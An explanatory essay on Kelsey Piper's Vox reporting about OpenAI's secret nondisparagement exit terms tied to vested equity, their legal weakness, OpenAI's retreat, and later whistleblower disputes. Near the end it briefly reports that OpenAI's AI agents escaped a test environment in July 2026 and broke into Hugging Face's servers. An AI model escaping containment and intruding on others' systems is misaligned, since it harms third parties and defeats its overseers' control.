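# Journalism as a check on AI labs: Kelsey Piper's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements

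## How OpenAI's exit terms kept former staff silent

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024 it was among the most valuable private companies in the world. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) described a share sale that valued it at $86 billion. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans, "benefits all of humanity". A nonprofit controlled the for-profit business, an arrangement meant to keep the company accountable to that mission.

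On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for the news site Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*). Those who refused or broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned. An OpenAI executive later acknowledged that the threat to equity dated from 2019. Within a week of the story, the company had dropped the terms and begun releasing most former staff from them. It is hard to say in general whether journalism can act as a check on AI companies, but this case is unusually well documented because Vox published the contracts.

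### Equity, secrecy and criticism

Equity, meaning an ownership stake, made up much of what OpenAI paid its staff. Business Insider reported a base salary of $300,000 plus a yearly grant of around $500,000 in profit participation units (PPUs), which give the holder a claim on future profits. These units vested, meaning that staff earned them in stages. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for the holding company behind the units, set a default schedule in which a quarter vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. People who work at start-ups tend to regard vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already earned.

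Holders could not easily turn their units into money. OpenAI was not publicly traded, and they needed the company's consent to transfer units to anyone. In practice they sold at tender offers, where the company let current and former staff sell to investors. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that three of these took place between mid-2021 and March 2024.

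OpenAI wanted two kinds of promise in return for this equity. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) protects confidential information. A researcher who has signed one may not, for example, publish the details of how her team trained a model. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism, whether or not the facts are secret. It would stop the same researcher from saying that her old employer neglects safety, even if she relied only on newspaper reports and her own opinion. Companies often pair the clause with a confidentiality term that keeps people from mentioning the agreement, as Axios' *Labor Board says non-disparagement clauses are unlawful* (2023) explained.

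### From a waiver of claims to a lifelong promise

When new staff joined OpenAI, their paperwork included a line saying they would lose their units unless they signed a "general release" within sixty days of leaving. In a general release, a departing employee ordinarily agrees not to sue over anything that happened during the job. Nobody Piper interviewed at OpenAI had given the line much thought. The 2023 holding-company agreement repeated the condition and added a requirement that became important later, that the release be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

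The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to one departing employee runs to 25 numbered paragraphs. It contains the expected waiver of claims, from unpaid bonuses to discrimination and whistleblowing. It also bars the employee from making "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. That promise has no end date, and OpenAI makes no matching promise about the employee. A separate paragraph requires the employee to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". If OpenAI could establish a breach, it could recover the equity and its legal costs. An employee who signed therefore risked losing the equity by criticizing OpenAI, even years later.

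In exchange the employee would "retain all equity Units" that had already vested. The release specifies no other payment.

The deadlines added pressure. The covering letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their units, but the release expired after seven days. In a second story on 22 May, Vox described two employees whose documents expired after a week. One asked for another week to review them and received an email repeating the seven-day limit. When the other asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that "we're just doing things by the book".

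Departing employees who examined the holding-company agreement found that OpenAI had other powers over their equity. Vox reported that the company could, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested holdings of any employee it terminated. The clause is somewhat narrower than that, applying to people whom the company removes as members of the holding company on listed grounds. These include "Cause" and a good-faith finding that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. A prominent critic could plausibly fit the second description, and OpenAI would decide whether they did.

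Another clause allowed the company to buy a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value". Staff had been filing tax documents that put the fair market value of each grant at $0, so some asked whether they could lose everything in a buyout. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0 or cancelled anyone's vested equity.

The agreement also let the company decide who could take part in tender offers, how much they could sell, when and at what price. OpenAI invoked this power when one former employee declined to sign the first release and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, the company stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead warned in new documents that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other chances to sell.

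### What refusing would cost

To see how the two threats differ, suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI in early 2024 with vested units worth $2 million, about four yearly grants at the rate Business Insider reported.

A departing employee who signs the exit agreement keeps her units and can hope to sell them at the next tender offer, but she must never criticise OpenAI. CNBC found that in at least two past rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff, so she might be able to sell all her units in a single round.

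If she refuses to sign and OpenAI carries out its threat to cancel her units, she loses all $2 million worth after 60 days but is free to criticise the company.

Now suppose she refuses under the later threat. Her account still shows $2 million of vested units, but she cannot sell them at a tender offer, or privately without OpenAI's consent. She also cannot count on income from holding them, because the company may never make a profit, according to the first page of the holding-company agreement. Their value to her depends on the chance that another way to sell will open up, such as a stock-market listing. If she puts that chance at one in ten, the units are worth about $200,000 to her, and refusing costs $1.8 million. If she puts it at one in two, refusing costs $1 million.

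OpenAI had no public listing in prospect in 2024, so the lower odds were the more natural guess. At those odds, exclusion from tender offers is nearly as strong a threat as cancellation. Exclusion also had an advantage for OpenAI, which could bar the researcher from every sale and still truthfully say, as it did after the first Vox story, that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

There is no evidence that OpenAI acted on its threat to exclude former employees from share sales. A spokesperson told CNBC in June 2024 that all eligible former employees had received offers to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". But the threat could still work, because a researcher had to decide before she could find out whether OpenAI would act on it, and OpenAI would also decide who could sell in later years.

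### Why the secrecy clause mattered most

The confidentiality paragraph kept the terms from becoming widely known, so job candidates didn't know to ask about them, staff didn't know to complain, and people thinking of leaving didn't know to see a lawyer early. Departing employees could discuss the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and were liable if any of these people talked. They could not warn their colleagues, who had signed the same line about a general release and probably took it for a formality. They had a week to decide whether to sign, and could not easily find out whether anyone before them had refused or what had happened to those who did.

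Piper reported that even acknowledging the NDA's existence would violate it. The wording in the published release is slightly narrower, covering its "terms and monetary settlement amount". But the promise not to criticise was itself one of those terms, so a former employee who told a reporter "I can't comment, I signed a nondisparagement clause" would have broken the agreement.

OpenAI's exit terms meant that outsiders could learn nothing about the company from former employees' silence. In the week of the first story, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of OpenAI's safety work, resigned, and Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Observers could not tell whether former staff kept quiet because they were content, were discreet, or stood to lose millions of dollars. An ordinary NDA protects particular secrets but leaves a former employee free to say that she is worried. OpenAI's terms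 also kept former staff from voicing general concerns, and hid that restriction from the public.

### Doubts about whether the terms would hold

Lawyers who read about the terms in May 2024 quickly questioned whether they were binding. One doubt was about consideration, the something in return that a promise generally needs to be enforceable. In a typical severance deal, the employer provides new money, and Fortune (2023) described the usual bargain as a couple of months' pay in exchange for silence. OpenAI's release offered departing employees only units that had already vested, and it is not obvious that letting people keep what they already own counts as consideration.

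OpenAI could have answered that the units had come with a condition from the start, so a leaver who had not yet signed a release did not own them outright. But staff had agreed to sign a release of claims, and a lifelong ban on criticism is not a claim that anyone can release. The phrase "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" gave OpenAI some latitude, but if it covered any term, staff had agreed in advance to whatever OpenAI chose to include. The same clause barred the company from using the release to diminish a leaver's rights relating to anything done after departure, which fits a waiver of past claims much better than a promise about future speech. On the text alone, the narrower reading, that staff had agreed only to release claims, looks stronger, though contracts may define words in unusual ways and California law, which governed the release, could have complicated the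 matter.

Labour law also limits what severance agreements can forbid. In its 2023 decision in *McLaren Macomb*, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces employees' right to act together over pay and conditions, ruled against severance agreements with overbroad gag clauses. Offering one is a violation whether or not the employee signs, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026). Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) reports that the board reaffirmed the decision in April 2026, in part because it lacked the majority it would traditionally need to overturn it. But the rule was of limited use to OpenAI's critics, because it does not protect supervisors and it concerns talk about working conditions. A researcher who wanted to say that the company was careless with a dangerous technology might fall outside it. OpenAI's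 release also contained an exception for labour rights that an employee cannot sign away.

In July 2024, lawyers for anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the company's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reported the allegations that the nondisparagement clauses had no exemption for reports to the SEC, and that the agreements required company consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, required secrecy about agreements that were themselves unlawful, and waived whistleblower rewards. The published release only partly matches this list. It requires written consent to disclose confidential information, but it also says that nothing in it stops an employee from giving information to a state or federal agency.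 The complaint may have been based on other versions. The SEC has fined companies for the wording of such agreements alone, including $10 million for the investment firm D.E. Shaw, according to Legal Dive. The SEC would not confirm to Legal Dive that it had received a complaint about OpenAI.

### How unusual the terms were

Some people who work with such contracts thought the outrage was overdone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that a professional who writes and executes employment agreements had contacted him to argue that OpenAI's conduct was mostly standard practice. This person argued that anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a nondisparagement clause, and that anyone who signs without consulting a lawyer has to live with the result. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, made a related point about tender offers, telling CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be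 "playing hardball" but that private companies generally keep wide discretion over the resale of their equity.

These defences cover less than they seem to. Brayley was talking about company control over share sales, not about using that control to obtain silence. Mowshowitz's contact did not think it fair to turn a "release of claims" into a permanent and secret ban on criticism, and called a seven-day deadline highly unusual; 21 days would have been more typical. The California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Nondisparagement clauses and company control over share sales were common enough, but nobody in this group defended making people keep equity they had already earned only by agreeing to a promise they had not known would be required.

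None of these lawyers cited a court ruling on OpenAI's terms, and there were few ways to get one. Employees who signed had agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. Those who refused would have had little to sue over until OpenAI cancelled their units or shut them out of a sale. A departing employee who suspected that the agreement was void could confirm it only by putting their equity at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI without signing, believed at the time that he was giving up his equity.

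## How Vox reported the story and how OpenAI answered

### What outsiders knew before the first story

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence. He later wrote that OpenAI's paperwork and messages made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed the exit agreement. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the money. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and could not sign, and the company accepted his decision.

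Kokotajlo estimated on an internet forum that the equity he gave up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His reply to a reader's question implied that the family kept the other 15%. TIME later valued the equity at about $2 million, which would have left them with roughly $350,000. Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future but wasn't yet sure what he would say.

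Other former employees were less forthcoming. A forum user asked William Saunders, who had resigned from one of OpenAI's safety teams in February, to confirm or deny that he had signed an NDA when he left, and warned him that "no comment" would look like a yes. Saunders replied, "No comment." Another user thought it safe to infer from repeated refusals to comment that former staff had signed an NDA that barred them from acknowledging it existed, and that it was presumably tied to their equity.

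The inference was correct, but forum users could not confirm it, and some offered other explanations. One suggested that little had leaked because people had left over ordinary office politics and had nothing interesting to say. Another reasoned that companies don't usually make people sign an NDA to keep equity they have already earned, so Kokotajlo must be talking about unvested equity, which anyone loses by quitting. That commenter later added a correction.

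### From the first story to the second apology

Piper published her story on Friday 17 May, at the end of a week in which OpenAI had launched a talking version of ChatGPT and Sutskever and Leike had left the company. The two had jointly led its team for controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. That morning Leike had explained his resignation, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People were already asking why other former staff said so little. Piper could answer because she had seen the exit agreement, and she reported that it was the reason.

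Piper said she and her Vox colleague Sigal Samuel had both contacted OpenAI, but the company did not comment in time for publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources regarded this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

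Piper posted more of the exchange on X, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). She had asked whether OpenAI would hold former staff to the agreements, or sue them for showing her the documents. The spokesperson referred her back to the statement. A person close to the company also told her, "Before Daniel K I don't know of a single person who hasn't signed". If that is right, OpenAI had hardly ever needed to cancel equity, so its record of never doing so is not evidence of restraint.

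Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the next day. He repeated that nobody had lost vested equity, but admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company had been correcting the paperwork for about a month and that any former employee who was worried could contact him.

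This apology dealt with the threat to equity but left in place the promises people had made because of it. Piper publicly asked Altman whether he would void those promises. Former employees had told her they wanted a clear statement that they were free of the agreement and could sell their equity at the next tender offer. Piper also said that many of the people she spoke to were frightened of Altman, so the offer to sort things out privately was of limited use to them.

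Piper's second story, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, some with executives' signatures. OpenAI first told Vox that it was contacting signers of the standard exit agreement to release them from the ban on criticism. That evening Vox added a fuller statement, in which the company also promised to remove the ban from its standard paperwork and said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". On 23 May Vox added three versions of the exit documents to the story.

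OpenAI went from a denial to a general release in five days and made its largest concession the day Vox published the signatures. Its own staff were also pressuring it, and Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company after the first story.

### How Piper built the second story

Piper ended the second story by briefly describing how she had reported it, focusing on three discoveries. She made the first when she read a termination contract and saw that the employee's "consideration" for signing was equity that had already vested. She knew how people in the technology industry think about vested equity, so she recognised what this meant, where an outsider might have seen routine legal language.

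She then compared the two sets of papers that OpenAI had sent to the former employee who hired a lawyer. Piper noticed that the company had switched to a second threat without defending the legality of the first.

She then looked up the holding-company agreement, which OpenAI had cited as the source of its authority over the equity. She confirmed it gave the company broad powers to cancel units and block sales, then scrolled to the last page to find out who had set this up. All three signatures were Altman's, dated 10 April 2023. She messaged her boss on a Sunday night to ask for a call. She doesn't give the date, but it was probably 19 May, the day after Altman had said he did not know.

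Piper also checked how widely OpenAI used these methods and how unusual they were. The seven-day deadline appeared in two employees' papers. She asked four experts in employment and labour law about OpenAI's "by the book" claim, though she quoted only one by name. She said that other leading AI companies had no similar policy, and that TikTok was the only other major company she found doing something comparable.

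On the afternoon the first story appeared, Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the machine-learning software PyTorch, asked on X whether it was true. About four hours later he wrote that several former OpenAI employees had told him it was.

Most of Piper's sources were anonymous, and former employees with equity at stake had an interest in the outcome. She also mixed reporting with opinion, calling Altman's apology "hollow" and the company's later statement "a huge step forward". But Vox published the key documents, so readers could check her main claims against the contracts without having to trust her or her sources. In a few places the contracts' wording was narrower than her summary. OpenAI apologised for the terms and did not dispute that the documents were real.

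### What the executives knew

The signature page started an argument about whether Altman had told the truth. His denial was vague. He might have meant he didn't know that OpenAI could cancel vested units, that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company, or that anyone was threatening to cancel units to obtain that promise.

The agreement that Altman signed lets OpenAI cancel the units of anyone who leaves without signing a general release, so he can't easily claim that he had no way of knowing about that power. His signature is weaker evidence that he knew about the ban on criticism, because the phrase "general release" gave him no more warning of the ban than it gave staff.

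The evidence against his colleagues is stronger. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the exit agreement that contained the ban. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the covering letter, which plainly stated the threat to equity. Their signatures prove that they had access to these documents but not that they read them, since executives may sign standard forms without looking closely. Still, it would be surprising if none of the three had noticed a threat that OpenAI was making to everyone who left with vested equity.

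In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon explained that the provision dated from 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago". He took responsibility for how long it had lasted. Altman gave a similar account. If both accounts are right, the company found the problem around the middle or second half of April, close to when Kokotajlo refused to sign. His refusal may have alerted them, though neither Kwon nor Altman said so.

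Even on this account, OpenAI kept using the terms after it knew about them. On 29 April, Lightcap signed exit documents containing the same threat, and Vox later published them. The company could have stopped sending out the old contract, or told recent leavers to ignore the deadline, in an afternoon, even if rewriting the contract took weeks. Someone at OpenAI also chose to threaten exclusion from share sales when the former employee with a lawyer resisted, which is hard to explain as old wording that nobody had reviewed. Vox could not establish who had authorised that threat.

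Some people defended Altman by arguing that he was too careful to have done this knowingly, since contracts this bad were bound to come out and cause a scandal. But the terms stayed out of public view for about five years. The agreement forbade people to reveal what was in it, and almost everyone signed, so someone who knew about the terms could reasonably have expected them to stay secret.

Mowshowitz did not believe Altman. He conceded that a chief executive cannot read every legal document and that many lawyers try to make contracts as one-sided as possible. But he asked around and reported that terms this aggressive were rare and that lawyers do not normally add them unless a client asks. He did not name his sources. If they were right, somebody at OpenAI wanted the terms, though not necessarily Altman. Vox asked the company how the clauses could have got into the holding-company agreement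 without Altman's knowledge, and did not get a direct answer.

Other outlets drew different conclusions from the same documents. Business Insider wrote that the second Vox story questioned Altman's claim. Gizmodo went further and wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Business Insider's wording fits the evidence better, because a signature doesn't prove that the signer knew what the document said.

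Sworn evidence came later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees had asked the court for permission to submit their views. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, stated in a declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's treatment of departing staff and how involved he was in it. This is the most direct accusation on the point, but Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, and a researcher would not necessarily have seen what Altman read or approved.

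The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and Altman's honesty became one of its main subjects. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer listed witnesses who had testified that Altman lied or misled people, including the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that when he was asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...*).

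This testimony gives some reason to doubt Altman's word in general, but it concerned other events and does not show whether he had read the agreement he signed in April 2023. The jury's rejection of Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) does not show this either, because the suit was about OpenAI's change of structure. On the public evidence, at least some senior people at OpenAI likely understood the terms well before April 2024, but it is unclear whether Altman was one of them.

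### How Mowshowitz used the reporting

Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter about AI, published *OpenAI: Exodus* on 20 May, between the two Vox stories. Much of it covered the departures of OpenAI's safety staff, and he counted seven in six months. He used Piper's posts to explain how the exit terms worked, then asked what they implied about everything former employees had said, or not said, over the years.

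Mowshowitz answered that readers should assume anyone who had ever worked at OpenAI was under a secret ban on criticism. This was a reasonable rule for weighing evidence, though too broad as a description, since Kokotajlo had refused to sign and Leike had just criticised the company in public. He also invited readers to "like" a post on X to signal that they were not under such an agreement, because people under one could not say so.

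Mowshowitz returned to the subject on 28 May, after the second Vox story, in *OpenAI: Fallout* (2024). He credited Piper as the source of the company's documents unless he noted otherwise. Vox had published them as images, and he converted these to text so that people could search and quote them. He also pointed to the 29 April date, which counted against OpenAI's claim that it had already been fixing the problem.

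Elsewhere he went beyond the documents and argued that tactics this extreme suggested OpenAI had something important to hide. That is possible, but a company with no particular secret in mind may also impose a broad ban out of habit or to avoid embarrassment. When Kokotajlo and other current and former employees spoke out in June, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer noted that other agreements might still be keeping people from saying more, so the thin allegations do not prove that OpenAI had nothing to hide.

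Mowshowitz also connected the exit terms to the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" and he returned within days. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the firing would have held if former staff had been free to describe their experiences with Altman. The contracts gave many potential witnesses a strong financial reason to keep quiet. But they don't explain why the board gave so few details, and Altman had other sources of support, including most employees and an arrangement to take them with him to Microsoft. Former staff might have helped the board's case, but it is hard to know whether their accounts would have prevented his return.

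Mowshowitz's most practical conclusion was that people should be wary of working at OpenAI. He first considered people who hoped to make the company safer from within. Kokotajlo had joined, refused to sign and helped bring the terms to light, but Mowshowitz argued that most people are not that brave and should not count on becoming so once they have colleagues to please and millions of dollars at stake. He thought they would tell themselves that they had to play along to keep their influence, and would never stop. Meanwhile, he argued, their work would help OpenAI build more powerful systems and improve its reputation.

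He told people who thought the safety worries were overblown and simply wanted a good job that an equity package was worth less than it appeared if the company could decide when, or whether, they could sell it. He added that anyone who could get a job at OpenAI could get plenty of others. He urged current employees to find out more about how the company was run, consider demanding changes, and ask themselves whether they wanted to stay.

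The warning about equity follows fairly directly from the contracts, which gave OpenAI control over sales. The advice to safety researchers depends much more on Mowshowitz's view of how people behave under pressure and of what OpenAI would do with their work. Someone could accept everything in the Vox documents and still think a careful researcher would do more good inside the company than outside.

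## What the reporting changed and what it left in place

In a memo obtained by CNBC, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism or the non-solicitation terms, which typically stop departing employees from recruiting old colleagues. A spokesperson added that OpenAI would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers.

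OpenAI made an exception for mutual nondisparagement clauses, which bind the company as well as the former employee. Piper said the people with these clauses included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. Someone who had bargained for a promise from OpenAI might want to keep it, but the company could have kept its side of the deal while freeing these people to speak. Its announcement did not offer that. The exception probably covered few people, but they were mostly senior and had seen much of how the company's leaders made decisions.

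The emails also differed. Former employees compared theirs under a forum post from about the end of May 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. OpenAI told some of them that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which seems to cover the secrecy clause too. It released others only from the nondisparagement and non-solicitation terms. One person in the second group, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, noticed that they could now criticise the company but still could not mention that the agreement had existed, so they could not announce their release. They asked human resources for permission and got it.

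### How many people OpenAI released

The forum post gave an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that over 500 people might have signed. Only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. According to the post, the emails had probably not gone to everyone. Its main concern was people who now worked on AI policy or safety testing, such as Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart.

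They proposed a "canary", an idea borrowed from internet companies that post a notice saying they have received no secret government demand for data and take it down if one arrives. Former OpenAI staff who were free of the ban would say so, and the more of them who did, the more strongly the others' silence would suggest that they were still bound.

Piper replied in another forum discussion that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had retracted the terms widely. She had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the retraction, and all of them later told her they were free of the terms. Many others had since confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email, apart from those with mutual agreements. OpenAI had not reliably emailed people who signed earlier, but it had released the ones she knew of who asked.

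Piper has the stronger argument. If OpenAI had released only half its former staff, chosen at random, the chance that all six of her contacts would be released was about one in 64. If it had released nine in ten, the chance was slightly better than even. Her contacts are therefore good evidence against a token release, but weak evidence against the possibility some of her critics feared, that OpenAI deliberately left out a few prominent people.

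The low number of public confirmations is less significant than it seems. Several people on the original list wrote in to say they had never signed, so the figure of 500 was too high. Others did not want to attach their names to a controversy, or may have had the same problem as the employee from 2017.

### Whether the reporting caused the change

OpenAI may have already been correcting the paperwork, as it claimed, but it was still sending out the old threat in late April. Altman's apology offered only to deal with worried individuals one at a time. OpenAI did not promise a general release until 22 May, after Vox had gone back to the company with signed documents, and it sent the memo the next day.

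OpenAI might well have changed the exit papers for future leavers without any press coverage, because Kokotajlo's refusal had shown that the threat could fail, and anyone who had not signed was free to describe it. But the reporting most likely led OpenAI to release people who had already signed. They could not complain in public, the company benefited from their silence, and neither Altman nor Kwon described a plan to free them that predated the story. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) likewise write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI "backed down in the face of media coverage", though they campaign for whistleblower laws and add no new evidence on the point.

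Piper's reporting and its effect depended on other people. Kokotajlo refused to sign, former employees leaked their contracts, and current staff pressed their managers, which few could have done before they knew about the terms. The timing was also bad for OpenAI. It had just lost the two leaders of its safety work, and the actress Scarlett Johansson was complaining that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. OpenAI might have responded more slowly in a quieter month.

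### Whether the promises would hold

Mowshowitz objected that a notice from OpenAI was not a new contract. The company had said it did not intend to enforce the old terms, but it could change its mind. A former employee who had gone on to lead research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised the same problem in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The exit agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

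The objection is sound but probably matters little in practice. If OpenAI sued someone who had relied on its written promise not to enforce a term, that person would have an obvious defence. OpenAI would also be suing a critic over terms it had publicly apologised for. The METR researcher had since received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and thought it would be against OpenAI's interests to sue anyone over reasonable safety criticism.

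Control over share sales was the more serious gap. The memo protected the units but did not promise that a critic could sell them. In late June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would also let current and former employees take part in tender offers on equal terms. Previously, former staff could sell much less than current staff. But this was a change of policy, and the holding-company agreement had given OpenAI discretion over every sale. Unless the company also amended that agreement, former employees who still held units had to trust it to keep the policy.

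### What former staff said next

On 22 May, the day of the second Vox story, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger announced on X that she had resigned from OpenAI. She said she shared the concerns of Sutskever and Leike, and called for better decision-making, accountability and transparency. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists her among those who were never subject to the agreement, so the release from it cannot explain why she spoke.

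The reporting is more closely connected to the open letter of June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, some of them anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks. Kokotajlo signed, though he had never been under the ban. Jacob Hilton had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, and the company had released him only days before the letter. The release removed a legal obstacle for him, but he may have spoken out anyway. Saunders, who had answered "No comment" when a forum user asked about an NDA, also signed the letter, though in his case a link to the reporting is only plausible.

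The twelve former employees who sought to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 were a more mixed group. They included Hilton, Saunders, Krueger and Kokotajlo, but also Rosie Campbell and Richard Ngo, who left in late 2024, after OpenAI had said it would take the ban out of its standard papers. For people who left that late, the new paperwork probably mattered more than the release. Markov's declaration, which accused Altman of lying to employees, is also linked to the reporting, because Altman had to tell staff and the public how much he knew about the exit terms after Vox exposed them.

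Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025. It owes more to the reporting than to the release, because it is largely a collection of material that was already public, including the story of the exit agreements. The release's effect on the anonymous whistleblowers who complained to the SEC in July 2024 is harder to judge, since nobody outside knows what they had signed or whether OpenAI had released them. Much of their complaint concerned confidentiality and whistleblower rewards, which some of the release emails did not mention.

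Anthropic also changed its terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied nondisparagement clauses to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements. It had started removing them on 1 June, he wrote, because they conflicted with its mission, and it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had left it unclear whether signers could mention them. The removals began ten days after the second Vox story, which suggests that the reporting prompted them, though McCandlish did not say so.

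It is hard to tell how much criticism the old terms prevented. The METR researcher, who had signed, wrote that the risk of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that she had probably never considered that OpenAI could take back her equity. She had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality held people back more, as did the labs' informal power to make life harder for critics' colleagues and the wish to be seen as a neutral expert.

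### Confidential information stayed confidential

The confidentiality she pointed to was the main limit on what Vox achieved. After May 2024, former OpenAI researchers could call the company's testing hasty, but they still could not publish the results that had led them to think so. Readers would have to take their word for it, and OpenAI could deny the charge without having to explain any particular document.

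AI labs have good reasons for much of this secrecy. They hold trade secrets, customers' data and details of security systems that could help an attacker. The signatories of the June 2024 letter asked for anonymous ways to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts, and for no retaliation against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Nobody in the dispute over the exit agreements was asking OpenAI to let staff publish whatever they liked.

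OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2026 showed how much this mattered. Around 1 October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* carried the company's first statement, which accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

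The researchers answered about a week later with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak's account concerned an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was the company's technical contact. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the letter's signatories said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were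 not about safety concerns or speaking out".

More details came out at the end of October. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The researchers maintained that they had never shared confidential information outside the company.

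Disappearing messages could point to concealment, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as confidential once someone has removed the sensitive parts. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access for six days after the Hugging Face breach, so it did not object to all sharing with those groups. An outsider cannot settle the question without knowing what the researchers sent. In 2024 Vox could print the contracts and let readers judge, but OpenAI says the material disputed here must stay secret.

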